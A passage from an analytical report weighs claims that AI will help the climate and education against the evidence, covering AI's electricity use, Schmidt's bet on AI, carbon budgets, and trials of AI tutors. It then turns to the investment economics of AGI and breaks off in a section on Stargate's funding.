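The IEA's April 2026 update, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3 percent of global final energy consumption. But energy companies told the agency that a lack of digital skills, fragmented data, and worries about privacy and cybersecurity held them back. Open-data policies covered only 10 percent of global electricity consumption. According to an Eco-Business headline, *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

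Data centers used 17 percent more electricity in 2025, and those focused on AI used 50 percent more, while total electricity demand rose 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency expects data centers' electricity use to grow from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or around 3 percent of the world's electricity.

This growth comes even though the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. People are giving AI more tasks, and much more energy-intensive ones. Generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. The IEA expects data center emissions to roughly double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 percent of the electricity sector's emissions.

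AI could also raise energy use indirectly. The IEA estimated that if AI speeds up economic growth, global energy demand in 2035 could be 1 to 4 percent higher than otherwise. That is roughly the size of the potential 3 percent saving, so AI could make companies more efficient and still leave the world using about as much energy as it would have without AI. The agency adds that energy policies and technologies will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth.

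### Where the "5 to 10 percent" came from

The best-known estimate has the weakest source. Google said that AI "could mitigate 5 to 10% of global greenhouse gas emissions by 2030" if proven applications were scaled up, as much as the European Union emits in a year. Others repeated the figure in published papers, and it appeared in a 2023 *Fortune* article. Joshi traced it to a 2021 blog post by Boston Consulting Group, which had extrapolated it from its experience with clients. Google was still using the figure in April 2025, in policy proposals for the European Union.

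Stern and colleagues also criticize the figure, which they take from a 2023 report by BCG and Google. They object that such studies have not been peer reviewed, don't fully disclose their methods, and come from companies that sell AI. They make the same objections to a Microsoft and PwC study that estimated 1.5 to 4 percent.

The IEA's 5 percent estimate is for 2035 and covers energy-related emissions, while Google's was for 2030 and covered all greenhouse gases, so the IEA's estimate does not confirm Google's lower figure. A consultancy's experience with clients is a reasonable basis for deciding which projects to try, but clients who hire consultants to cut emissions are not typical of the world economy.

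### Joshi's review of 154 claims

Joshi, an analyst who has worked for renewable energy companies, traced the Google figure as part of a wider review of the evidence behind such claims. Six campaign groups commissioned the review and published it before an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the Green Web Foundation, one of the six. The others were Beyond Fossil Fuels, Climate Action Against Disinformation, Friends of the Earth U.S., the Green Screen Coalition and Stand.earth.

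Joshi chose eight prominent publications that media coverage often repeated: two chapters of the IEA's *Energy and AI*, the paper by Stern and colleagues, a comment in *Nature* by a Microsoft executive, three other Microsoft publications, and Google's 2025 environmental report. In September and October 2025, he collected all 154 of their written claims that an AI technology would reduce emissions, including indirect claims about efficiency or the cost of clean power. He put 18 claims about adapting to climate change in an appendix and did not examine the sources' modeling.

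For each claim, Joshi recorded the type of AI and the strongest evidence cited. Only 26 percent of the claims cited published academic research, and 36 percent cited nothing. Another 29 percent relied on corporate publications, and 8 percent on news media, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished papers. Even the IEA cited some poor sources. For a claim that AI could prevent up to half of building material waste, it cited the website of a cost-estimating company, where Joshi found no primary evidence.

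Joshi classed 150 of the claims as "traditional" AI, such as prediction and computer vision. Only four were about consumer generative AI, general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. All four came from a 2023 Microsoft document, and one was merely that an AI assistant helped programmers write code faster. Joshi found no case in which a consumer generative system had led to a verifiable and substantial cut in emissions.

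The review shows convincingly that many climate claims in prominent publications come with little or no evidence. Its figures are a less reliable guide to the whole industry, because half the sources came from Microsoft and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Joshi also counted narrow-purpose generative models, such as those that design chemicals, as traditional AI, which makes the split of 150 to 4 more lopsided. A claim without a citation may still be true, since a company can measure its own fuel savings without publishing them.

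His search also ended before general-purpose models began solving famous problems in mathematics. The distinction between consumer products and scientific tools is now less clear than it was in 2025, though solving mathematical problems doesn't in itself reduce emissions.

Earlier work by the IEA and by Stern and colleagues contains a serious case against Joshi's conclusion that a net benefit lacks "any credible basis". Both compared AI's potential emissions savings with emissions from all data centers, including those that run chatbots. By the IEA's figures, existing tools could offset all 350 million tonnes of data center emissions by achieving only a quarter of their potential, because data centers emit so little compared with the whole economy. In an article for RiEnergia, the agency said fears that AI would supercharge climate change appeared overstated, as did hopes that AI alone would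 solve the emissions problem. Stern and colleagues allow 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes for data center emissions. Subtracting the highest of these figures from their lowest estimate of savings still leaves a net cut of 1.6 billion tonnes.

Joshi did not test these calculations, though he argues that weak examples undermine the models built on them. He also describes the benefits of traditional AI as "dwarfed" by generative AI's energy use, but he can't show this by comparing numbers of claims with amounts of electricity.

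His better argument is that the benefits and the harms come from different technologies. He cites scenarios from the energy company Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. David Rolnick, a researcher who co-founded the organization Climate Change AI, is tired of hearing one technology used to justify the other. "We can have the former without the latter," he wrote, meaning helpful AI without energy-intensive AI. If he is right, AI as a whole could reduce emissions while the pursuit of AGI could still increase them. An investor who wanted only the savings the IEA describes could fund heating controls and leak detection without funding AGI.

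### Schmidt's bet

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has made an argument that does depend on more powerful AI. In October 2024, he spoke in Washington at a conference held by a think tank he funds, according to Disconnect. TechSpot reports that when asked whether the world could meet AI's energy needs and still achieve its climate goals, he answered that it would miss those goals anyway, because "we're not organized to do it". He said he would prefer to "bet on AI solving the problem" than to hold AI back and be left with the problem anyway.

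Schmidt assumes that better batteries and power lines won't be enough because AI's energy needs will far exceed the gains. This is a fair description of the AI industry, whose electricity use keeps rising despite efficiency gains, but not of the world's energy system, where data centers remain a small part of demand.

He also assumes that the world will miss its climate goals whatever happens to AI. He is probably right about the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but further emissions would still do harm after that target is missed. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total CO2 people have emitted, by about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes, and stopping at 1.7°C would be much better than stopping at 2°C.

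The premise that unconstrained AI will solve the problem has the least support. Schmidt himself said in July 2025 that "we don't know what AI will deliver" (Fortune, 2025). AI's record in mathematics has since made it more plausible that AI could contribute important ideas. But Schmidt thinks the world is too badly organized to meet its climate goals, and the same world would have to build and pay for whatever AI invents. The argument may also be circular, because AI is supposed to provide an energy breakthrough, and Altman, who has invested in a fusion company, has said that one is essential for AI's future.

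Schmidt presents betting on AI and constraining it as the only choices, but a government could instead require new data centers to supply their own clean power, or fund narrow AI tools directly. In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus objects that Schmidt conflates different kinds of AI and has a large financial stake in the industry. Marcus also doubted that generative AI could reason well enough to help. Later progress has weakened that doubt, but his objection about conflating different kinds of AI still holds.

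The best argument for Schmidt's position may be that AI companies are large customers for clean energy. Technology companies signed around 40 percent of corporate contracts to buy renewable power in 2025. Their conditional agreements with small nuclear reactor projects grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts by April 2026. Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, therefore calls AI an "energy maker" as well as an energy taker. This benefit would not require AGI to invent anything. But the IEA also expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas generation at data center sites by 2030, mostly in the United States.

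### What a year of waiting costs

A carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before warming reaches a given level. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes. It projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. At that rate the budget would last about three and a half years.

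Waiting also makes the later cuts steeper. Suppose emissions stay at *E* a year for *w* years, then fall in a straight line to zero over *T* years. The total is *Ew* + *ET*/2. Setting this equal to the budget *B* gives

*T* = 2(*B*/*E* − *w*)

Each year of waiting therefore takes two years off the time available for the cuts.

| Years of waiting | Budget left (billion tonnes) | Time to reach zero | Cut needed each year (billion tonnes) |
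|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 6.9 years | 6.2 |
| 1 | 107 | 4.9 years | 8.8 |
| 2 | 63 | 2.9 years | 14.8 |
| 3 | 20 | 11 months | All 43.3 in under a year |

Even if cuts began now, emissions would have to fall every year by 14 percent of today's level. The Global Carbon Project projects that fossil emissions will fall by only 0.4 percent in 2026, and part of that fall is due to conflict with Iran disrupting oil supplies. This supports Schmidt's pessimism about the 1.5°C goal, but it also means AGI would have little time to help meet it. If AGI arrived at the end of 2028, within the range Hassabis now forecasts, two more years of current emissions would have used 58 percent of the budget. The golden era Hassabis predicts would begin in 2036 at the earliest. By then, nine years at today's rate would have added about 390 billion tonnes, more than two and a half times the budget, and raised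 temperatures by nearly 0.2°C.

Schmidt did not propose that everyone else stop cutting emissions, though, and the emissions his bet would directly add are much smaller. In the IEA's high-growth case, data centers emit 500 million tonnes in 2035. If they emitted that much every year for ten years, the total would be 5 billion tonnes, or about six weeks of the world's current emissions. AI would offset that if it brought the whole decline in emissions forward by six weeks. With Stern and colleagues' highest figure for data centers, the decline would have to come about four and a half months sooner.

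On these numbers, the bet is reasonable if AI is an addition to other climate action. It becomes a very bad one if governments and companies postpone emissions cuts because they hope AI will provide a solution. Delaying the whole decline by a single year adds more than eight times as much to emissions as data centers do in those ten years.

### Earlier technologies that promised time

Hopes for future technology have accompanied delay in climate action before. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) divides international climate policy since the late 1980s into five phases. In each, governments and researchers framed the goal differently and looked to somewhat different technologies to reach it.

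| Phase | How people framed the goal | Prominent hopes |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilize greenhouse gases | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Cut emissions by a percentage | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Limit the concentration of CO2 | Carbon capture, with or without bioenergy |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–2012 | Stay within a carbon budget | Removing CO2 from the air, mainly with bioenergy |
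| Paris, 2015 | Limit the rise in temperature | More removal, and possibly reflecting sunlight |

Carbon capture and storage, which traps CO2 at a power station and buries it, is the clearest example. Supporters said it could cut a fossil-fuel power station's emissions by up to 90 percent. Few power stations installed it, but McLaren and Markusson found that builders could justify new fossil-fuel power stations by describing them as ready to add carbon capture later. The next hope was to combine carbon capture with bioenergy, by growing plants, burning them for power and burying the CO2.

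Economic models made such promises more influential. Modelers looked for the cheapest way to meet a target and discounted future costs, counting them for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 5 percent, removing a tonne of CO2 for $300 in thirty years counts as costing $69 today. The cheapest plan would therefore use that removal instead of cutting a tonne of emissions now for $100, even if nobody has shown that the removal will work at the necessary scale. McLaren and Markusson argue that each promise made cuts seem less urgent and so helped politicians put them off. They stress that the people who made the promises may have done so in good faith.

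Their history shows that promises and delay went together, but it can't show how much faster emissions would have fallen without the promises. High costs and public opposition also slowed climate policy. Most of their national examples come from the United Kingdom, and they say little about the technologies that succeeded. According to the Global Carbon Project, solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in global energy demand. Optimism about these technologies was justified, and governments supported it by subsidizing installation while the equipment was still expensive. By contrast, the CO2 that new removal methods capture in a year currently offsets less than 30 minutes of global fossil emissions.

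AGI resembles carbon removal more than solar power, because nobody can install it yet and its supporters expect it to make a hard problem cheap to solve later. But official climate scenarios don't rely on AGI to balance the carbon budget, so it lacks the role in economic models that made carbon removal so influential. In the delays that Joshi documents, AI slowed climate action through its demand for electricity, whether or not anybody believed that it would one day fix the climate. US utilities have extended the lives of coal plants to supply data centers, and Australia's Climate Change Authority weakened its recommended target for 2035 partly because of the expected growth of data centers.

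## Can AI transform education?

An AI tutor doesn't need a clinical trial, so a company can offer it to anyone with a phone as soon as it works. Education should therefore be one of the first areas where developers' promises come true. Altman and Zuckerberg have promised personal tutors, which Altman says will teach at each child's own pace. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, predicted that children's AI tutors would offer "the machine version of infinite love" (Prakash, 2023, *Marc Andreessen predicts that children will have their own A.I.-powered tutors*).

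Many people who promise that AI will transform education rely on one paper, "The 2 Sigma Problem" (1984). In it, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations and challenged researchers to find a cheaper way to get the same result. Sal Khan, who founded the free learning site Khan Academy, called his May 2023 TEDx talk "The Two Sigma Solution" and used it to promote Khanmigo, an AI tutor that Khan Academy built with early access to OpenAI's GPT-4.

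### What Bloom's result meant

A standard deviation, which statisticians write as the Greek letter sigma, measures how widely scores spread around the average. Researchers use it to compare experiments that set different tests:

effect size = (average score with tutoring − average score without it) / standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of two standard deviations moves a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to the 98th, or from 15th place to first in a class of 30. Paul von Hippel, an education researcher, writes in Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* that this is something like five years of learning for older students.

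Bloom's figure came almost entirely from the dissertations of two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Von Hippel read both and found that the experiments were small but well designed. Anania and Burke randomly assigned children in fourth, fifth and eighth grade to different kinds of teaching for three weeks, and the tutored children finished two standard deviations ahead of those in ordinary classes.

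But the tutored children also got extra help that children in ordinary classes did not. After each unit's quiz, those who scored below 80 percent (90 percent in Burke's study) went over their mistakes and took a new quiz. In the third week of Anania's experiment, scores on the second quiz were 30 percentage points higher than on the first. Another group had the extra quizzes and corrections but no tutor, a method called mastery learning. They finished about 1.1 standard deviations ahead of the ordinary classes, which leaves roughly 0.9 for tutoring. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, attribute 1.2 to mastery learning and 0.8 to tutoring.

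The test also made the effect look larger. Anania and Burke chose topics the children had never studied, probability and map-making, and tested the children only on those. Children who know nothing about a topic can improve a lot on a narrow test in three weeks. A 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies found an average effect of 0.84 on tests the researchers wrote, but only 0.27 on standardized tests.

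Later reviews find smaller effects because they average over many more programs and tests. VanLehn's 2011 review, summarized in a table in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012), found that human tutoring had an average effect of 0.79 across ten comparisons with no tutoring, enough to move the child in 15th place to about 6th. A 2020 review of 96 randomized studies found an average effect of 0.37, enough to move the same child to about 11th, and none of the programs came close to Bloom's figure.

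An effect of 0.37 standard deviations is still impressive, since most educational programs achieve 0.1 or less. But human tutoring is expensive. In Chicago, daily tutoring by Saga Education raised math scores by 0.16 to 0.37 standard deviations and cost $3,500 to $4,300 per student per year. An AI tutor that did as well for a few dollars would be extremely valuable, even if it fell far short of two standard deviations.

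### Film, teaching machines and online courses

People have made similar claims about earlier technologies. In 1913 Thomas Edison, whose company made films, predicted that books would soon be obsolete in schools and that motion pictures would completely change the school system within ten years. Teachers showed films but continued to use books.

In the 1950s the psychologist B. F. Skinner promoted teaching machines, which presented a subject in short steps, asked a question at each step and immediately told the student whether the answer was right. The first computer tutors in classrooms worked in much the same way. Kulik and Fletcher estimated these tutors' typical effect at about a third of a standard deviation, which was useful but did not transform schools.

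More advanced programs, called intelligent tutoring systems, gave hints on each step of a problem. In 2001 Albert Corbett of Carnegie Mellon University claimed that such systems were "solving the two sigma problem". Kulik and Fletcher found a median effect of 0.66 across 50 evaluations, but its size depended heavily on whether researchers used their own test or a standardized one. They cite a review of school mathematics that found an effect of only about 0.05.

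Online courses went through the same cycle of high expectations and disappointment, but faster. In 2012 Sebastian Thrun, who had just founded the online course company Udacity, predicted that within 50 years only ten institutions in the world would provide higher education. Most people who enrolled in these courses did not finish them, and by late 2013 Thrun called Udacity's product "lousy".

AI tutors could still succeed where these earlier technologies disappointed, because a language model can discuss a child's own mistake. A film can't respond to a confused child, and older software could only display hints written in advance. But people often abandoned online courses for reasons that a better explanation would not have changed.

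### Trials of AI tutors

Good evidence on AI tutors is very recent. In March, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys et al., 2026) found only 20 studies of AI in education that gave strong causal evidence, and none of them tested students in American schools. By November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues had raised the count to 52, including five new studies of students in American schools. The table shows some of the most informative trials.

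| Students | What they used | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 Harvard undergraduates | A physics tutor built for the course, in place of a class | One lesson | Gains about twice as large |
| About 1,000 high school students in Türkiye | GPT-4, either unrestricted or limited to hints | Four sessions | Later exam scores 17 percent lower with the unrestricted version |
| Secondary school students in Nigeria | A chatbot after school, with teachers present | Six weeks | English scores up 0.23 standard deviations |
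| Students at 11 schools in Ghana | A math tutor on WhatsApp | Two school sessions a week | Math gains 0.36 standard deviations larger |
| 770 high school students in Taiwan | An AI tutor that also chose the order of problems | Five months | Exam scores up 0.15 standard deviations compared with a fixed order |
| Below-grade-level students at 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Two school years | Math scores up 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year |
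| 2,379 undergraduates at a US public university | A tutor built into their courses | One course | Grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

In the Harvard trial, Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave every student one lesson in a well-designed class and another with the AI tutor, in random order. The tutor's advantage is more impressive because the comparison was with good teaching rather than no teaching. But Harvard students are unusually capable and motivated, and they took the test immediately after each lesson.

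Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, who ran the Turkish trial, also tested the students after taking the AI away. Practice scores had risen by 48 percent with unrestricted GPT-4 and by 127 percent with a version that gave hints, according to CAQA, an Australian training consultancy. Neither group's practice gains carried over to the later exam without AI. Students who had used the unrestricted version did 17 percent worse than students who had never had access, and those who had used the hint version did about as well as students who had never had access.

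Students in the World Bank's after-school chatbot program in Nigeria made gains in an ordinary school setting, but they also got extra lessons and a teacher's guidance. The comparison group received no after-school program, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the chatbot.

The Tennessee trial in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) is the closest test so far of a tutor for every child. Some grades at each school used Khan Academy and Khanmigo in the daily sessions for students who were behind in math, while other grades kept their usual lessons. Students assigned to the program gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. In the second year, the estimated effect of taking part for the full year was 0.14 standard deviations. That is 7 percent of two sigmas, and would move the child in 15th place to about 13th.

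In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan says he wants to "anchor on" the 0.14 figure. It is a reasonable estimate of what the whole program does for students who take part, but weak evidence for the AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low report that the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. They suggest this was because students didn't use Khanmigo much. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

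The Tennessee program cost about $15 per student per year. Even compared with Saga's best tutoring result at its lowest price, it produced more than 35 times as much learning per dollar. Schools can't get a larger effect by spending more on it, but they could still reasonably adopt it.

The university trial is more worrying. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, found that students with the tutor participated much less in their courses' online activities, by 0.90 standard deviations. Their grades were 0.37 lower than in other sections of the same course. Across all courses the difference was 0.29, with weaker evidence. Grades can also reflect participation, so they may exaggerate how much less the students learned. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts the disappointing college results with hints from another study by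 the same researcher that a little AI-powered math practice might help struggling middle schoolers.

### Hints, answers and teachers

The simplest explanation for the Turkish result is that students let GPT-4 do the work, and a much larger survey fits this. In 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, tested more than 760,000 students aged 15 for PISA, its international comparison of schools. Those who used AI almost every day to draft writing assignments scored 28 points lower in science than those who almost never did, after adjustment for family background, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). The OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* equates 20 points with about a year of learning.

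This gap doesn't show that AI caused the lower scores, because students who are already struggling may ask it for more help. The pattern also depended on how students used AI. Those who used it "to help me learn" about once or twice a week outscored those who did so more often, less often or never. *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026) concludes that students who perform a task well with AI have not necessarily learned anything, and that tools designed for teaching tend to produce more lasting gains.

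Withholding answers isn't always better, though. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment with 199 American college students in which those who immediately got the answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. In Türkiye, the helpful version hid the answers but also used guidance from teachers, so the quality of its hints may have mattered more than the hiding. A student who is completely stuck may also learn more from a worked example than from another question.

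The same review includes a small classroom study of an AI tutor for middle schoolers. The tutor improved their results on the material they had practiced only when they had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. This requirement is a simple form of mastery learning, which accounted for about half of Bloom's effect.

Teachers can make AI more useful by checking what it produces. In five British secondary schools, expert tutors reviewed AI-drafted messages before students saw them, and these students did at least as well as those taught by human tutors alone. In another trial, AI suggestions helped human tutors, especially inexperienced ones, get more students to master a topic. But when secondary teachers in Türkiye got a general AI assistant, they mostly used it to generate materials and changed very little. Their students became less motivated, and the students of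 weaker teachers got lower scores.

Even a well-designed tutor can't help students who don't use it. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a reading tutor that students were supposed to use for two 30-minute sessions a week. Students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report. Assigning people to encourage the students increased use but didn't improve reading scores, perhaps because use remained so low.

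### Is a lack of explanation the main obstacle?

The promise of a personal tutor is clear about what AI would produce, but it is weak on the first of the five questions, which is what obstacle AI would remove. Developers assume that children fall behind mainly because nobody has explained things to them in the right way. This is true for many children, and an endlessly patient tutor with expert knowledge could help them a great deal. It would do much less for the students in Tennessee who could already reach a patient tutor with one click and didn't ask it anything.

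Many other obstacles to learning have little to do with how well the material is explained. *Optimizing AI's Role in K-12 Education* (Sexton, 2026) notes that 24 percent of American schoolchildren missed at least a tenth of the school year in 2024. An AI tutor on a phone could help an absent child catch up, but it can't remove whatever keeps the child away from school. Other students are tired, bored or embarrassed to ask for help. Some may also see less reason to learn a skill that AI already performs well.

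Students have to act on an AI tutor's output, and teachers have to find time for it. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied Khan Academy in India and blamed poor results elsewhere largely on technical problems, crowded timetables and teachers' doubts. When schools had help with these problems and supervised students' practice, learning improved greatly.

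The need for practice also limits how fast students can learn. AI can explain fractions in seconds, but a child still needs many hours of practice to become good at them. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, compares learning to exercise, noting that "we do not become fit by watching sports". A better tutor can make each hour more productive, but students who delegate the practice don't gain what it was meant to teach them.

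Developers have not said what result would count as failure. A good benchmark would be the one von Hippel suggests in Education Next, a gain of a third of a standard deviation on a broad test, achieved at low cost and on a large scale. Researchers should also test students at least a year later, without letting them use AI, to check whether the learning lasts. Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet that gains from AI persist for long. Khan Academy's leaders have acknowledged that, three years after its launch, Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for most students.

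Students get fewer explanations where classes are huge or teachers are poorly trained. An estimated 70 percent of 10-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text. Oreopoulos and Low note that educational software tends to have larger effects where it replaces especially weak teaching, and the results from Ghana and Nigeria are consistent with this. The case for AI tutors is therefore stronger in these countries than in wealthy ones, provided schools have electricity, devices and somebody to supervise.

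None of these gains required AGI. The trials in Ghana and Nigeria used models that are now far out of date. In VanLehn's table, older software that guided students through each step of a problem had an effect size of 0.76, almost the same as human tutoring, though mostly in subjects with well-defined problems. Schools that want these benefits can start with existing systems, supervised practice and regular quizzes.

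More capable AI might still help motivate students by remembering them for years, watching them work, noticing confusion before they ask for help and making lessons more interesting. Oreopoulos and Low say their results don't rule this out. But they found no detectable change in how often students messaged Khanmigo when Khan Academy made it open automatically in January 2026. Khan Academy has since redesigned it to participate more actively throughout practice, and a trial of that version would better show what a more attentive tutor can do.

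## How does the promise of AGI help to raise money?

Most of the benefits that researchers have measured so far in clinics, buildings and schools came from narrow tools or from AI systems already on sale. An investor who wanted only those benefits could fund them for a small fraction of what AGI developers are asking for. But investors can fund AGI without thinking it likely, as long as they think it is possible and would be extremely profitable.

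### A small chance of a very large gain

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies and expect most of them to fail. Suppose a fund invests $5 million in each of 20 companies, or $100 million in total. If 19 become worthless and one returns 60 times the investment, the fund gets back $300 million. A manager who rejected every company that would probably fail would also reject the one that made the fund profitable.

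The same reasoning works for AGI with larger numbers. Let *C* be the cost of the attempt, *V* the amount investors would capture if it succeeded, discounted to today's money, and *p* the probability of success. If a failed attempt returns nothing, investors break even when *pV* = *C*, so

*p* = *C*/*V*

If companies must spend $1 trillion and investors could capture $20 trillion, the investment breaks even at a 5 percent chance of success. An investor who saw a 90 percent chance of failure should still invest, because a 10 percent chance of $20 trillion is worth $2 trillion.

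Accountants can add up the cost afterwards, but nobody can verify the probability of success or the size of the payoff, because there are no earlier AGIs to compare with. The table shows the expected profit on $1 trillion of spending, in trillions of dollars, for a range of guesses about probability and payoff.

| Probability of success | Prize of $5 trillion | Prize of $20 trillion | Prize of $100 trillion |
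|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.95 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.75 | 0 | 4 |
| 20% | 0 | 3 | 19 |

So the same project can look like an almost total loss or a nineteenfold profit, depending on two guesses. A speech about abundance can help raise money by increasing the listener's estimate of the prize, even though it doesn't change the cost of a data center. Since the prize has no obvious upper limit, a large enough promise can justify almost any spending at almost any probability of success.

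At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a five-year delay would cut the present value of the prize from $20 trillion to $12.4 trillion and raise the break-even probability to 8 percent.

AGI also differs from a venture fund's usual bets, which mostly succeed or fail separately. People who invest in AI developers, chipmakers and data centers are largely betting on the same event. The cost has grown too. In an August interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) discussed more than $10 trillion of AI capital spending by the end of the decade. For a $20 trillion prize, spending $10 trillion makes sense only if the chance of success is at least 50%, so the size of the prize no longer justifies betting at long odds.

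In one respect the formula is too harsh, because data centers can earn money without AGI. If they would return an amount *R* in that case, the break-even probability becomes

*p* = (*C* − *R*)/(*V* − *R*)

If ordinary business would recover $800 billion of the $1 trillion, investors need only about a 1 percent chance of the $20 trillion prize to break even. If it would recover the whole trillion, they would break even without AGI. Much of the argument about AI investment is therefore about how much ordinary business would recover (*R*).

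### What the public gains and what shareholders keep

Developers usually describe AGI's value to humanity, but investors get only the part of that value that companies can charge for. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Customers got most of the rest, largely because competition brought prices down.

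At that rate, an AGI worth $20 trillion to humanity would bring its makers $440 billion, less than half of the $1 trillion they had spent, so shareholders would lose heavily even though the world gained. To collect $20 trillion, the makers would have to create something worth about $900 trillion, or roughly eight years of the world's economic output. The comparison is rough, because Nordhaus counted only profits above an ordinary return on capital and averaged over very different innovations. AI developers might keep more if they have few rivals. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from it than other buyers and can outbid them. Their investors would benefit, but customers would probably pay more.

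AI companies face plenty of competition for now. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Altman rightly presents the falling price of AI as a benefit to everyone, but it helps shareholders only if customers buy so much more that revenue still grows.

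Venture investors describe AI's promise to one another in terms of market size, with little reference to disease or the climate. In late September 2026, Pat Grady, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, recorded a briefing for Boston College's investment committee. According to Beliūnas (2026), in *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing*, Grady compared AI with the market for services, worth $10 trillion to $20 trillion, rather than the $650 billion market for software. In other words, AI companies would collect money that customers now pay for people's work.

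These figures are sales, not profits, but they show where a $20 trillion prize could come from. Suppose AI companies took a fifth of a $20 trillion market, kept 20 percent of their sales as profit, and had a stock market value of 25 times their yearly profit. They would have $4 trillion in sales and $800 billion in profit, and would be worth $20 trillion. If the market were $10 trillion, they would be worth half as much. An AI that did this work could make its owners very rich even if it cured no diseases. A cure for cancer might mostly benefit patients and the drug company with the patent, while the AI developer collected a fee for computing.

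Grady also told the committee that AGI had arrived in November 2025, when Anthropic's coding agent showed it could do long, complex work on its own. His firm, Sequoia Capital, had already published *2026*, an essay declaring that AGI "is here, now" in the form of agents that work for long periods. Yet David Cahn, a partner at the same firm, predicted a year of delays for AGI in *AI in 2026*. If AGI means software that companies can already buy, investing in it is close to an ordinary bet on sales. So a fund that says it is investing in AGI may not be betting on anything like the future Altman or Hassabis describes.

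### OpenAI's warning and the Microsoft clause

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a company that could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. An investment that returns either 100 times the money or nothing breaks even on average if it has a 1 percent chance of success.

OpenAI's operating agreement said that investors should view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Most risky companies warn that investors will lose their money if the company fails, but OpenAI also warned that money might not matter if it succeeded. In the formula, *V* could be small even when *p* is large, because a society transformed by AGI might tax the gains heavily, share them out or make them pointless. It is fair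 to read the warning as both a caution to investors and a very grand claim about the product.

OpenAI was just as vague about how it would earn the return. At a public event in 2019, Altman said it had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to make them money. OpenAI has since begun to earn revenue in more conventional ways, through subscriptions and sales to businesses. In October 2025 it dropped the cap on investors' returns and gave them ordinary shares.

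Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, one of the largest early ones, makes more sense as a bet on products than on AGI. Microsoft committed more than $13 billion, yet under the AGI clause in their contract it would have lost its rights to new technology once OpenAI declared AGI, just when that technology became most valuable. An investor interested mainly in AGI would be unlikely to accept such terms. Microsoft could accept them because it earned money from the models that came before AGI, by building them into its office software and selling them through its cloud service. It may also have thought that AGI was too remote, or too hard for OpenAI to declare, for the clause to matter.

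Each later version of the contract made the AGI clause matter less. The companies agreed to define AGI by about $100 billion in profits, so Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI was earning that much. The revision of October 2025 let Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if a panel of experts confirmed before then that AGI existed. Since April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft have not depended on AGI either, and the contract now uses fixed dates instead.

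### Who paid for Stargate?

At the White House in January 2025, Stargate's backers said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would start investing $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, the software company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, were to provide the first equity (money in return for a share of ownership). Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote that the backers didn't have the money, and Altman said Musk was wrong.

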